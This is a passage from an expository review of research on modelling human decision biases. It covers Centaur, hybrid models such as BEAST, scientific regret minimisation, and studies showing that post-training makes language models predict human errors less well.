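Fitting a theory's parameters doesn't help if the theory is wrong, and rival theories can explain the same data. In the experiments with boxes, people who decide when to stop drawing tend to be influenced more by recent draws than by early ones. They may forget the early draws, or they may keep a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new amount, so that the effect of older amounts fades.

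Wulff and colleagues found that the advantage of recent draws disappeared when experimenters fixed the number of draws. Neither theory predicts this. People took more draws on average in those experiments, which should have strengthened the effect if they were forgetting earlier draws and left it unchanged if they were keeping a running estimate.

Another possibility is that people who control their own sampling stop when they see something decisive. The decisive draw would then be among the last, even if people remembered every draw equally well. Wulff and colleagues don't consider this explanation settled either. An imitator based on forgetting or a running estimate could have matched the results of the first kind of experiment and failed to match those of the second.

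### Biases in combination

Real decisions can involve several biases at once. A person choosing a pension may face an anchor, a frame, a small probability and a long delay on one page. Most studies test one bias at a time, which shows how each works alone but not whether another strengthens or weakens it.

In the 2004 gambles, learning from draws made people 28 percentage points less likely to gamble on a 10% chance of winning $32, but 36 points more likely to gamble on a 10% chance of losing $32. A researcher who had tested only gains could have concluded that experience makes people cautious. An imitator that adds one fixed amount to the chance of gambling for experience and another for losses could not reproduce this reversal.

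The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of biases. Ten biases form 45 pairs. The simplest test of a pair needs four groups of participants: one with neither bias, one with each bias alone, and one with both. At 100 people per group, testing every pair separately would take 18,000 participants. Experiments that vary all ten biases together could use fewer people, but researchers would still have to consider 120 combinations of three biases, as well as different wordings, stakes and populations.

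### What carries over

Despite these problems, many regularities hold across very different settings. In all 61 countries, Ruggeri and colleagues found discounting and every anomaly they looked for, including the tendency to become more patient when both rewards are far away. But these regularities describe populations and not everyone in them, since 46% of participants showed none of the anomalies.

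Differences between countries may be fairly stable too. *Universal time preference* combines several surveys into one index of patience, which correlates at 0.89 with the estimates from a survey of 76 countries. This correlation overstates the agreement, since that survey appears to be one of those used to build the index.

Predictions about individuals are also possible with the right measurements. Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference in people's answers about their attitudes, and this factor extended to risky activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with scores from a retest six months later, in a subgroup of 109 people. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.91 for questions about smoking. To predict whether someone will take a risk with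 their health, an imitator would probably do better to ask about their habits than to watch them choose between lotteries.

Predictions about groups are safest when the people and choices resemble those already studied. In a new setting, a designer can often rely on the direction of a bias but should measure its size again. For a single question, a small pilot study can be enough. If it samples 100 people at random, its estimate of the share who will choose a gamble has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. By comparison, using the figures for described gambles would have given errors of 28 to 52 points in the 2004 experiment. But a designer can't run a pilot for every question if the imitator has to answer thousands, so the imitator also needs to generalise from questions that people have already answered.

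## Can large behavioural data sets replace hand-written models?

In recent years, researchers have trained neural networks on very large collections of human choices to predict how people will answer untested questions. These networks usually predict people better than hand-written equations do if the new questions resemble the old ones, but their advantage is much less reliable on unfamiliar experiments. A network that predicts a person's next choice well may also behave unlike a person when it runs on its own. One of the best predictors of risky choice still contains a hand-written theory, and researchers have also used networks to find out where their equations go wrong.

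### Thirteen thousand gambles

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* what was then the largest study of risky choice. They asked people online to choose between gambles in about 13,000 problems. Most earlier experiments had used dozens or hundreds.

With so many problems, they could let a network learn the shape of a theory's curves instead of assuming a formula. Their prospect-theory network, for example, had to assign a value to each amount and a weight to each probability, but both curves could take whatever shape fit the data. They then removed such restrictions step by step and measured how much the predictions improved. Oh and Gobet, who review this work, report that the network independently arrived at prospect theory's S-shaped value curve. It also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

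Many of these regularities concerned context. In both expected utility theory and prospect theory, a certain $50 has the same value whatever the alternative is. Predictions improved when the network's value for the $50 could depend on the alternative, such as a 5% chance of $1,000 or an even chance of $120. If people's valuations also depend on the alternative, studies that offer different alternatives will produce different parameter estimates for the same people, which might explain part of the disagreement about loss aversion.

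A network with that much freedom is hard to learn from because its many numbers have no individual meaning. Peterson and colleagues therefore also built a more readable model, which switches between two value curves and two weighting curves depending on the problem. It predicted almost as well as the network.

### Putting a theory inside the machine

A network with no built-in theory of human behaviour needs a lot of data to learn what psychologists already know. Ori Plonsky and colleagues avoided this by combining a network with a hand-written theory called BEAST. The theory assumes that people estimate a gamble's average payoff and also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes with a bias such as treating all the outcomes as equally likely.

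The other part is gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. Its inputs are BEAST's prediction and a description of the gambles. Suppose BEAST predicts that 60% of people will take a gamble, but people have taken similar gambles about 5 percentage points less often than BEAST predicted. The trees can learn to subtract the 5 points without learning the 60% from scratch.

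The hybrid won a 2018 competition to predict risky choices. In the full study, published in 2025, Plonsky and colleagues reported that it also beat both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of purely behavioural models. It predicted well in experimental settings absent from its training data. The theory was therefore still useful when data were plentiful, although it predicted less accurately on its own than the hybrid did.

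In 2019, David Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues combined theory and data in a different way. They first trained a network on choices simulated from BEAST, which cost nothing to produce, and then adjusted it with a smaller number of real human choices. The network therefore starts from the theory's predictions of how people choose and uses the expensive human data only to improve on them.

### Finding the mistakes that matter

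Researchers can also use large data sets to find what is wrong with a theory, but the theory's largest prediction errors are a poor place to look. Suppose 16 people answer each of 10,100 problems, and a theory predicts an even split on every one. The theory is right about 10,000 of the problems, but the true split on the other 100 is 70/30.

Chance alone will push the observed share at least 25 points away from 50% in about 770 of the 10,000 problems. The observed share will be that far from 50% in only about 45 of the 100 problems that the theory gets wrong. A researcher who goes through the biggest misses will therefore find about 17 chance results for every real error in the theory.

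In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed a solution called scientific regret minimisation. The researcher trains a black-box network on all the data, then compares the theory with the network's predictions instead of the raw choices. A well-trained network can't predict flukes, so where its predictions clearly differ from the theory's, there is probably a pattern the theory misses. In the example, a network that had learned what the 100 problems have in common would predict about 70% for them and about 50% for the rest. The researcher looks at the problems with the largest gaps, works out what the theory lacks, adds it and repeats the comparison.

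The method needs a network that predicts better than the theory, and training one usually takes a lot of data. Oh and Gobet describe a study of planning by Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), who trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game. The networks exposed systematic failures in a model of how people search for moves, and nobody could have detected those failures from the raw data. Ordinary psychology experiments are far smaller, so most researchers could use the method only if they had a network that already predicted human behaviour well in general.

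### Centaur on new people and new experiments

Centaur is an attempt to build such a general network. Binz and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama on Psych-101, their collection of data from 160 experiments. They transcribed each participant's session into text by hand, trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

They also tried three kinds of experiment that were not in the training data. One was a familiar learning task with a new story, in which participants rode magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another added a third option to a task with two. The last used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. The researchers had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for each test, where lower is better.

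| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did. The specialised models, which include prospect theory and several models of learning, typically gave it 57%. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one.

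The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit such a model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it for everyone in the test. Centaur could adapt to each new participant because its input included their earlier choices. In the test with a third option, the specialised model also had to use parameters fitted to the two-option version. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among three options.

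Much of Centaur's advantage seems to come from using a person's earlier choices, at least in two experiments where Binz and colleagues could check (Peterson's collection of gambles and the study of patience in 61 countries). When Centaur had to predict each response without seeing the rest of the session, it did about as well as the specialised models and achieved roughly half of what an ideal predictor could. An assistant meeting a new customer would also have no earlier choices to use.

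The logic result should also be read with caution, because an even guess among the five options on a law school test question would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur did. This comparison is rough, since the experiment may have included other kinds of response. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning improved a prediction that remained poor, which does not show that Centaur captures how people reason in a new domain.

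Binz and colleagues ran six further tests on material outside Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored better than plain Llama in all six, but the difference in one, a long sequential decision task, could easily have been due to chance.

### An equation that caught up

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur for scientific regret minimisation on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Participants chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts had rated positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

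Binz and colleagues first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices from the transcripts. According to this explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this rule into an equation, which fitted better than the three strategies in the original study. The equation's AIC was 181.7 and Centaur's was 72.5 (lower is better), so the equation still missed a lot of predictable behaviour.

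To find it, they looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the equation did. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = σ × (ratings weighted towards the best expert) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The first part gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the first and fourth experts like product A, and only the last three like product B. Product A scores 1.125 on the first part and 2 on the second, and product B scores 0.875 and 3. With σ at 0.7 and a softmax sensitivity of 4, the new equation gives product A a 38% chance. The strict rule gives it 2%, because product B has more positive ratings.

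The new equation had an AIC of 71.7, level with Centaur's. It has only two adjustable numbers for each person, σ and sensitivity, and anyone can see what it assumes about people. The researchers scored it on the same participants whose choices had suggested the change, so a stronger test would use new participants. Even so, for this task the network was mainly useful for finding where the earlier equation was wrong, and once the researchers had corrected it, they no longer needed the network to make predictions.

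### Predicting a person and acting like one

A machine that imitates people has to both predict and act. Scoring one choice at a time, as in the tests above, can make a bad model of a person look good.

Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often at the start, and halfway through the odds swap without warning. The person plays the first machine 55 times, notices the change and plays the second 45 times. Now take a model that always gives a 99% chance to the person repeating their last choice. It correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, with an excellent average log loss of 0.06. But when the model plays the game, it switches at random, regardless of its winnings. In about 37% of games it never switches.

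In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur has this weakness. AlphaFold is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins well enough for biologists to use it in place of some experiments. The researchers had Centaur play three games. Before each choice, it read a history that included its own earlier choices.

The first game was like the slot machines. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 choices the odds swapped. People usually switch within several turns. Centaur adapted only weakly. In some runs it stayed with the first option to the end, and in others it switched between the two as if at random. Llama without Centaur's training played more like a learner, although it was worse at predicting. However, the choices the models had to predict in this game came from a simple learning equation, not from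 people, so the game is better evidence of how Centaur plays than of how well it predicts human choices.

In the second game, the horizon task, people get either one free choice or six. With six, they are more willing to try an uncertain option early on, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted the human choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when Centaur played the game itself, the number of remaining choices didn't affect its play the way it affects people's.

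Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task, and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.12 points on average, against 52.78) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. This seems to contradict Namazova and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total earnings and an estimate of how much each player explored, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of choices left. A player could match people's average earnings without exploring for the same reason. Neither study settles whether Centaur explores for the same reason as people, but a designer who needs a model to explore at the right times can't rely on matching averages.

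The third game was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work out the rule from being told whether they are right. The rule then changes without notice, and people sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the new one. Centaur made both mistakes, but much more often than people do, so it imitated them poorly despite making the right kinds of error. A specialised model was better at both predicting and playing.

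Centaur did better in another of the original simulations, the two-step task. In this task, a first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and a second choice there may earn a reward. Some people repeat whatever first choice was followed by a reward, while others also consider whether that choice led to its usual place. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated players, like the human players, included both types and mixtures of the two. Centaur can evidently reproduce variety among people in some tasks, but researchers have so far tested this in only a handful of its 160 experiments.

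### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Other critics suspect that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. People's responses often follow simple sequences, such as repeating a key or alternating between two, and a network can exploit these without using information about the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), after finding that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when given little more than a participant's past choices.

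Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further. They took the four tasks in which Centaur predicts people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

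Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two of the four when given only the choices. It also beat them on all four when told to output J, although following that order should have ruined its predictions, since participants pressed other keys as well. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

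The experiment with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the record it was given showed a participant who was plainly not pressing J every time. A human reader asked to guess the next key would also have ignored the instruction. The results without instructions are harder to dismiss. They imply that Centaur might do badly if an experimenter changed only the instructions, for example by asking people to avoid the best option instead of choosing it, at least until the first few choices revealed the change.

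Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so the instructions and context were of some use. An outside commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* adds that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach.

Oh and Gobet trained their own, smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from 27 experiments one layer at a time. They measured the remaining performance on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is an even guess. The right-hand column converts this into a score for a hypothetical two-option experiment where the model normally scores 0.50 and an even guess scores 0.69.

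| What the model could read | Share of performance kept | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Vague words in place of what people saw and were told | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Little except past choices | −0.26 | 0.74 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, which agrees with Liu and Ding. Most of the total loss (75.7%) came when Oh and Gobet kept the layout of each turn but replaced its content, for example changing a small white triangle to "a shape" and a win of 50 points to "some points". Past choices alone were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

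These models therefore use what the participant saw and what feedback they got, so the shortcut explanation does not hold for them in general. The figures may exaggerate how much the models use this information, though, because a model with no information could still score zero on this scale by giving each option equal probability. A score below zero means the model was confidently wrong, probably in part because its training data contained no text this vague.

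Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier turns. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and each judgement was independent of the last. The predictions did change, as they should, in an experiment where each offer depended on the previous answer.

### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

The same study found that Centaur is far larger than it needs to be for the experiments it was trained on. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, matched it on new participants once Oh and Gobet allowed more parameters to change during fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain on familiar experiments came from the behavioural data. Fine-tuning improved a model's score by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved it by only 0.019.

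Extra participants also help less and less. Oh and Gobet increased the training data from a sixteenth of Psych-101 to all of it in four doublings, which improved their largest model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. They kept all 160 experiments in every version, so these figures show only the benefit of adding more people who do the same experiments. Nobody has yet measured the benefit of adding more kinds of experiment.

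Such models probably need more varied training data. On familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet's eight main models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101 (part of its successor, Psych-201), they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model with no behavioural training, which scored 0.869. A designer modelling a new kind of experiment could therefore do better with a larger ordinary language model than with a small one trained on millions of human choices.

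Psych-101 also doesn't let researchers follow a participant from one experiment to another, so a model trained on it can't learn whether people who are impatient with money also take risks in a game. Adding more participants wouldn't fix this. The weak correlations between risk tasks suggest that there may be few such links to learn, but a data set built this way can't test that.

### Prediction without explanation

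Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object to Centaur for a different reason. They accept that it predicts behaviour but deny that this leads towards a theory of the mind, because Centaur doesn't specify any mental mechanism. A real theory rules things out; for example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the true one if the training data contained it.

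A missing explanation matters even to a builder who only wants an imitation, because if the training data don't show a human limit, nothing else in the model supplies it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and found both very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur could recall 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could claim a reaction time of one millisecond, according to a news report in *Science*. A model with a built-in memory limit of seven items would be unable to recall 256 digits, even if its training data never showed that limit.

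More encouragingly, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took over it, as people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to do. A statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. Both findings can be true, because Centaur's uncertainty can help to predict people's delays even if Centaur doesn't produce realistic delays itself.

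Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants didn't do the same experiments. In one task, 463 people had to respond to some signals and hold back from others, while Centaur read a written account of it. Nobody has given that text to people to see whether they respond as the original participants did. Until someone does, any difference or similarity between Centaur and the participants might come from the change of format.

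In a second paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur does only one task, not 160. It is given the start of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues. They imagine an infallible demon that compares any two tasks by their environment and by the procedure used to perform them. For each of the 12,720 possible pairs of Centaur's experiments, the demon would find the two tasks identical.

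This describes well what Centaur does and explains why ignoring the instruction to output J was reasonable. But the conclusion depends heavily on counting the procedure as part of the task. By that definition, any system that uses one general method for everything does only one task, however varied its results. The definition also doesn't help predict which experiments Centaur will get wrong.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives more direct evidence that good predictions don't show that a model works the way people do. It reports that other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy on the two-step task with no training on it, only a description of its structure. Some of the differences from Centaur were not statistically significant.

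### Theories discovered on simulated people

An imperfect imitation might still help psychologists invent theories. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, using a program that does research on its own. Their group includes several of Centaur's creators and one of the critics who had found that Centaur behaved unlike people.

The program starts with two theories about how people choose between products with several ratings. Language models design experiments in which the theories predict different choices, and Centaur simulates the participants. Another language model selects the theory that did better, and the program rewrites the other. After 25 rounds it had produced two new theories without any new human responses. The researchers then tested the new theories on ten experiments with real people.

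| Theory | Squared error on human choices | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best rating that differs (starting theory) | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Count which product wins on more ratings (starting theory) | 0.161 | 40 points |
| First theory found on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Second theory found on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Best theories found on people | 0.018 | 13 points |

The better of the two new theories combines familiar ideas. Under this theory, people look at the ratings in order of reliability and stop if one difference stands out from the others. Otherwise, they add up all the ratings, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The theory predicted people's behaviour almost as well as theories that the same program had found by experimenting on humans, even though those had the advantage of being developed on these same ten experiments.

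Jagadish and colleagues argue that a flawed simulator can still lead to a sound theory, because it only has to be accurate enough to show which of two theories is better. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose product A, another predicts 40%, and the truth is 75%. A simulator that predicts 65% is wrong by 10 points but still favours the right theory. As the theories' predictions get closer together, the simulator has to be more accurate, and the researchers recommend switching to human participants at that stage.

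The result comes from one run on one kind of task, which was very similar to an experiment in Centaur's training data. Participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so the task avoided the long sequences in which Centaur goes wrong. The two starting theories were also crude, so beating them is weaker evidence than matching the theories found using data from people.

### Writing programs for mistakes

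Language models can also help researchers write explicit models of individual errors, which used to be too laborious to do on a large scale. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, did this for people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

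Each puzzle has a short computer program that applies the correct rule. The researchers showed a language model this program and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so the program would produce that answer. They ran every altered program and kept only those that reproduced the person's grid exactly. After setting aside trivial wrong answers, they tried to explain 7,402 others this way and succeeded for 49.1% of them.

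In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a simpler rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. In about 45% of the errors that the researchers could reproduce, people likewise did the right thing to an object but picked the object by the wrong feature. LeGris and colleagues compare this to Kahneman's attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a harder one. Here the easier question is written as a line of code, which Kahneman's verbal theory did not provide.

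The programs for wrong answers were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on the puzzles with human-written solutions. The method tends to shorten programs anyway, but a control run on correct answers shortened them by only 5%. When a program fitted some of a puzzle's examples but not all, it fitted only the first example or first few in 41% of cases and only the last in 17%. Both results would be expected if people settle for a simple rule and stop checking early, a form of satisficing.

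However, LeGris and colleagues start from an answer that someone has already given, and they often find more than one program that produces it. To imitate people on a new puzzle, an AI would need to estimate how likely a person is to pick the rightmost shape, the largest one or the correct one, and the programs don't yet provide those probabilities.

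## Do language models make human errors?

Language models make some of the same errors as people. But training them as assistants tends to make their answers less like people's, and many of their remaining mistakes are ones people rarely make.

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it should also learn the mistakes in that text, as *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests. If most people who write about the jacket expect to pay £56, then £56 is the most likely next word.

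But published text isn't a fair sample of human thinking. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that blog posts, news articles and books are edited, which removes many mistakes. The classic problems also tend to appear alongside their solutions. A page that mentions Linda the bank teller probably also explains the conjunction fallacy, so a model trained on it may learn the right answer along with the wrong one.

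### The first tests

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz treated GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a participant in psychology experiments. It did as well as people or better on many tasks, but small changes to the tasks' wording could make it do much worse, probably because the original versions were in its training data.

The same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models questions like the one about the bat and the ball. The smallest models mostly gave odd answers with no pattern. Larger ones gave the intuitive wrong answer, as many people do, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly.

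Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, examined what kinds of mistakes language models make as well as how many. They gave seven models 12 tasks, including the Linda problem and the Wason selection task, and asked each question ten times. The table shows results for four of the models. Their remaining responses were either correct answers with faulty reasoning or no answer.

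| Model | Correct, with sound reasoning | Typical human error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 2.5% | 16.7% | 60.8% |

All seven models made fewer typically human errors than errors of other kinds. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three. Llama 2 wrote that keeping the first door would lose and switching would win, then concluded that switching made no difference. Many people give the same answer, but for a different reason.

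The models also gave different answers when asked the same question again, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count as another kind of irrationality. This inconsistency is weaker evidence that the models differ from people, because people also change their answers to repeated questions. A model that represents a whole population should vary even more than one person does.

In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a wider set of tests and found that larger models were generally more rational. Models also did better on concrete problems than on abstract ones, as people do with Wason's cards. However, some of the tests were questionnaires about emotions and habits of thought, and a model's description of its own emotions is poor evidence of how it reasons.

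Later training doesn't remove every bias. Itay Itzhak and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training had introduced or strengthened three biases, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Studies of a few biases in a few models could therefore suggest either that later training reduces bias or that it increases it.

### What post-training does

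The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues is a much broader test. It uses Psych-201, the collection of nearly 26 million human responses, to compare base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from Qwen, Llama and Olmo, three families whose developers publish both versions. The researchers used negative log-likelihood to score how well each model predicted the responses of participants set aside for testing.

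The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The table shows the difference as an effect size *d*, calculated for each experiment and then averaged. It also includes two attempts to make models more human-like.

| Change to the model or its input | Effect size *d* | Fit to people |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | 0.11 | Worse |
| Training to reason step by step | 0.14 | Worse |
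| Training to process images | 0.07 | Worse |
| Adding a description of the participant | −0.02 to 0.02 | Almost unchanged |
| Centaur's training on human choices, tested on new tasks | 0.28 | Better |

The harm from post-training has a *d* below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. But scores for single responses vary widely, which keeps *d* low even when the model's predictions have changed a lot.

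The jacket problem can illustrate this. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a standard formula for training that rewards good answers but penalises moving far from the base model:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{base}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{r/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the base model correctly gives the mistaken answer, £56, a probability of 85%, the right answer, £57.60, earns one more unit of reward, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the 15% for £57.60 by 2.72. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the mistake has a probability of only 68%. The expected score worsens from 0.42 to 0.50 nats, and if each response counts as one score, *d* is 0.17. An effect that is negligible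 by convention can therefore mean that the model underestimates the probability of a common mistake by 17 percentage points.

### More than a loss of variety

A simpler explanation would be that post-training makes models too certain. A model that became almost certain of £56 would score much worse on the jacket problem. But £56 would still be its most likely answer, so it would correctly guess each person's answer just as often as before.

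Binz and colleagues therefore used experiments with a fixed set of options to check how often each model's most likely answer matched the participant's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Greater certainty alone can't explain that, because it doesn't change which answer is most likely. Post-training must have changed the most likely answer on some questions. In the jacket example, quadrupling the reward would cut the probability of £56 to 9%, and the model's most likely answer would then be right for only 15% of people.

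The damage was greatest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the scores cover all responses, not only errors. For example, a model could lose accuracy by misjudging which words people associate, without becoming more rational.

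The average gap between base and instruction-tuned models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so developers seem to be producing better starting points for imitation and then moving further away from them. The best model was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, partly because the developers had released no base model of that size in newer generations. Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on commercial models whose base versions are private.

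Centaur's result suggests that the aim of a model's later training matters more than whether it had any. Training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions on tasks it had not seen by an average of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. Oh and Gobet's results are a reason for caution, because most of their models trained on human choices did worse on new experiments than the best model without such training.

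### Games and lotteries

Shapira and colleagues found that how much post-training harms a model's ability to predict people depends on the situation. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

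The result reversed when there was no history to react to. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won by 61 to 32 on the first round, but the base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues argue that people start out fairly close to textbook behaviour, then begin to retaliate, return favours and judge each other's reputations. Human raters approve of some of these behaviours less than others, so training on their approval may suppress the ones they like less.

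The textbook standard for such games is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In one-round games, the correlation with equilibrium play was 0.28 for the base models' predictions, 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.62 for people's actual choices. Post-training moved predictions towards equilibrium, but people's choices were still closer to it. The base models imitated people poorly in these games because their predictions were not rational enough.

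The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice. The way the studies scored predictions may explain part of the conflict. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which doesn't penalise exaggeration. A model that predicts 90% whenever 60% of people choose an option, and 10% whenever 40% do, correlates perfectly with people, but its log loss is 0.98 nats, which is worse than a coin flip. The models in the Psych-201 study could also read each participant's earlier choices, while the models given the lottery problems saw none.

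### Describing the person to the model

A popular way to get human-like answers is to give the model a persona, such as a 35-year-old German with a university degree. Earlier studies found that personas can help models reproduce the answers of groups. Binz and colleagues tested whether personas also help models predict an individual's answers.

They put a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's real age, gender, nationality and education, and any diagnoses or questionnaire scores on record. The benefit was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. It was no greater in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

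This is less surprising given how weakly such facts predict choices. A person's country predicts little about their patience, for example, and questionnaire scores predict little about their behaviour in risk tasks. A participant's earlier choices, which the models were already given, are probably more informative. A persona might therefore help more at the start of a session, before the participant has made any choices.

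Personas didn't undo the effects of post-training either. Shapira and colleagues told models to act as a naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional player, and base models still won at least 94% of the comparisons with every persona. A company that simulates customers with an assistant and invented biographies may get plausible averages, but given these results it has little reason to trust the prediction for any one customer.

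### The right score with the wrong mistakes

A model can err as often as people do without making the same errors. Human errors can be specific, as they are on abstract rule puzzles. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 of the ARC puzzles about coloured grids. People solved about 90% of the puzzles in one experiment and 80% in the other, and those who got a puzzle wrong often gave the same wrong answer.

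Chance can't explain why people made the same mistakes. Even the smallest grid, three-by-three with ten colours, has a billion possible answers, yet Ahn and colleagues repeatedly found five or more people submitting the same wrong one. A program that solved 80% of the puzzles and coloured the rest at random would match people's accuracy but reproduce almost none of their errors. The study tested only people, but model builders can use its records of shared mistakes as a more demanding test than accuracy alone.

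Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested each of eight recent models on probability problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems designed to trigger wrong intuitions. The best model scored 84% on the second set.

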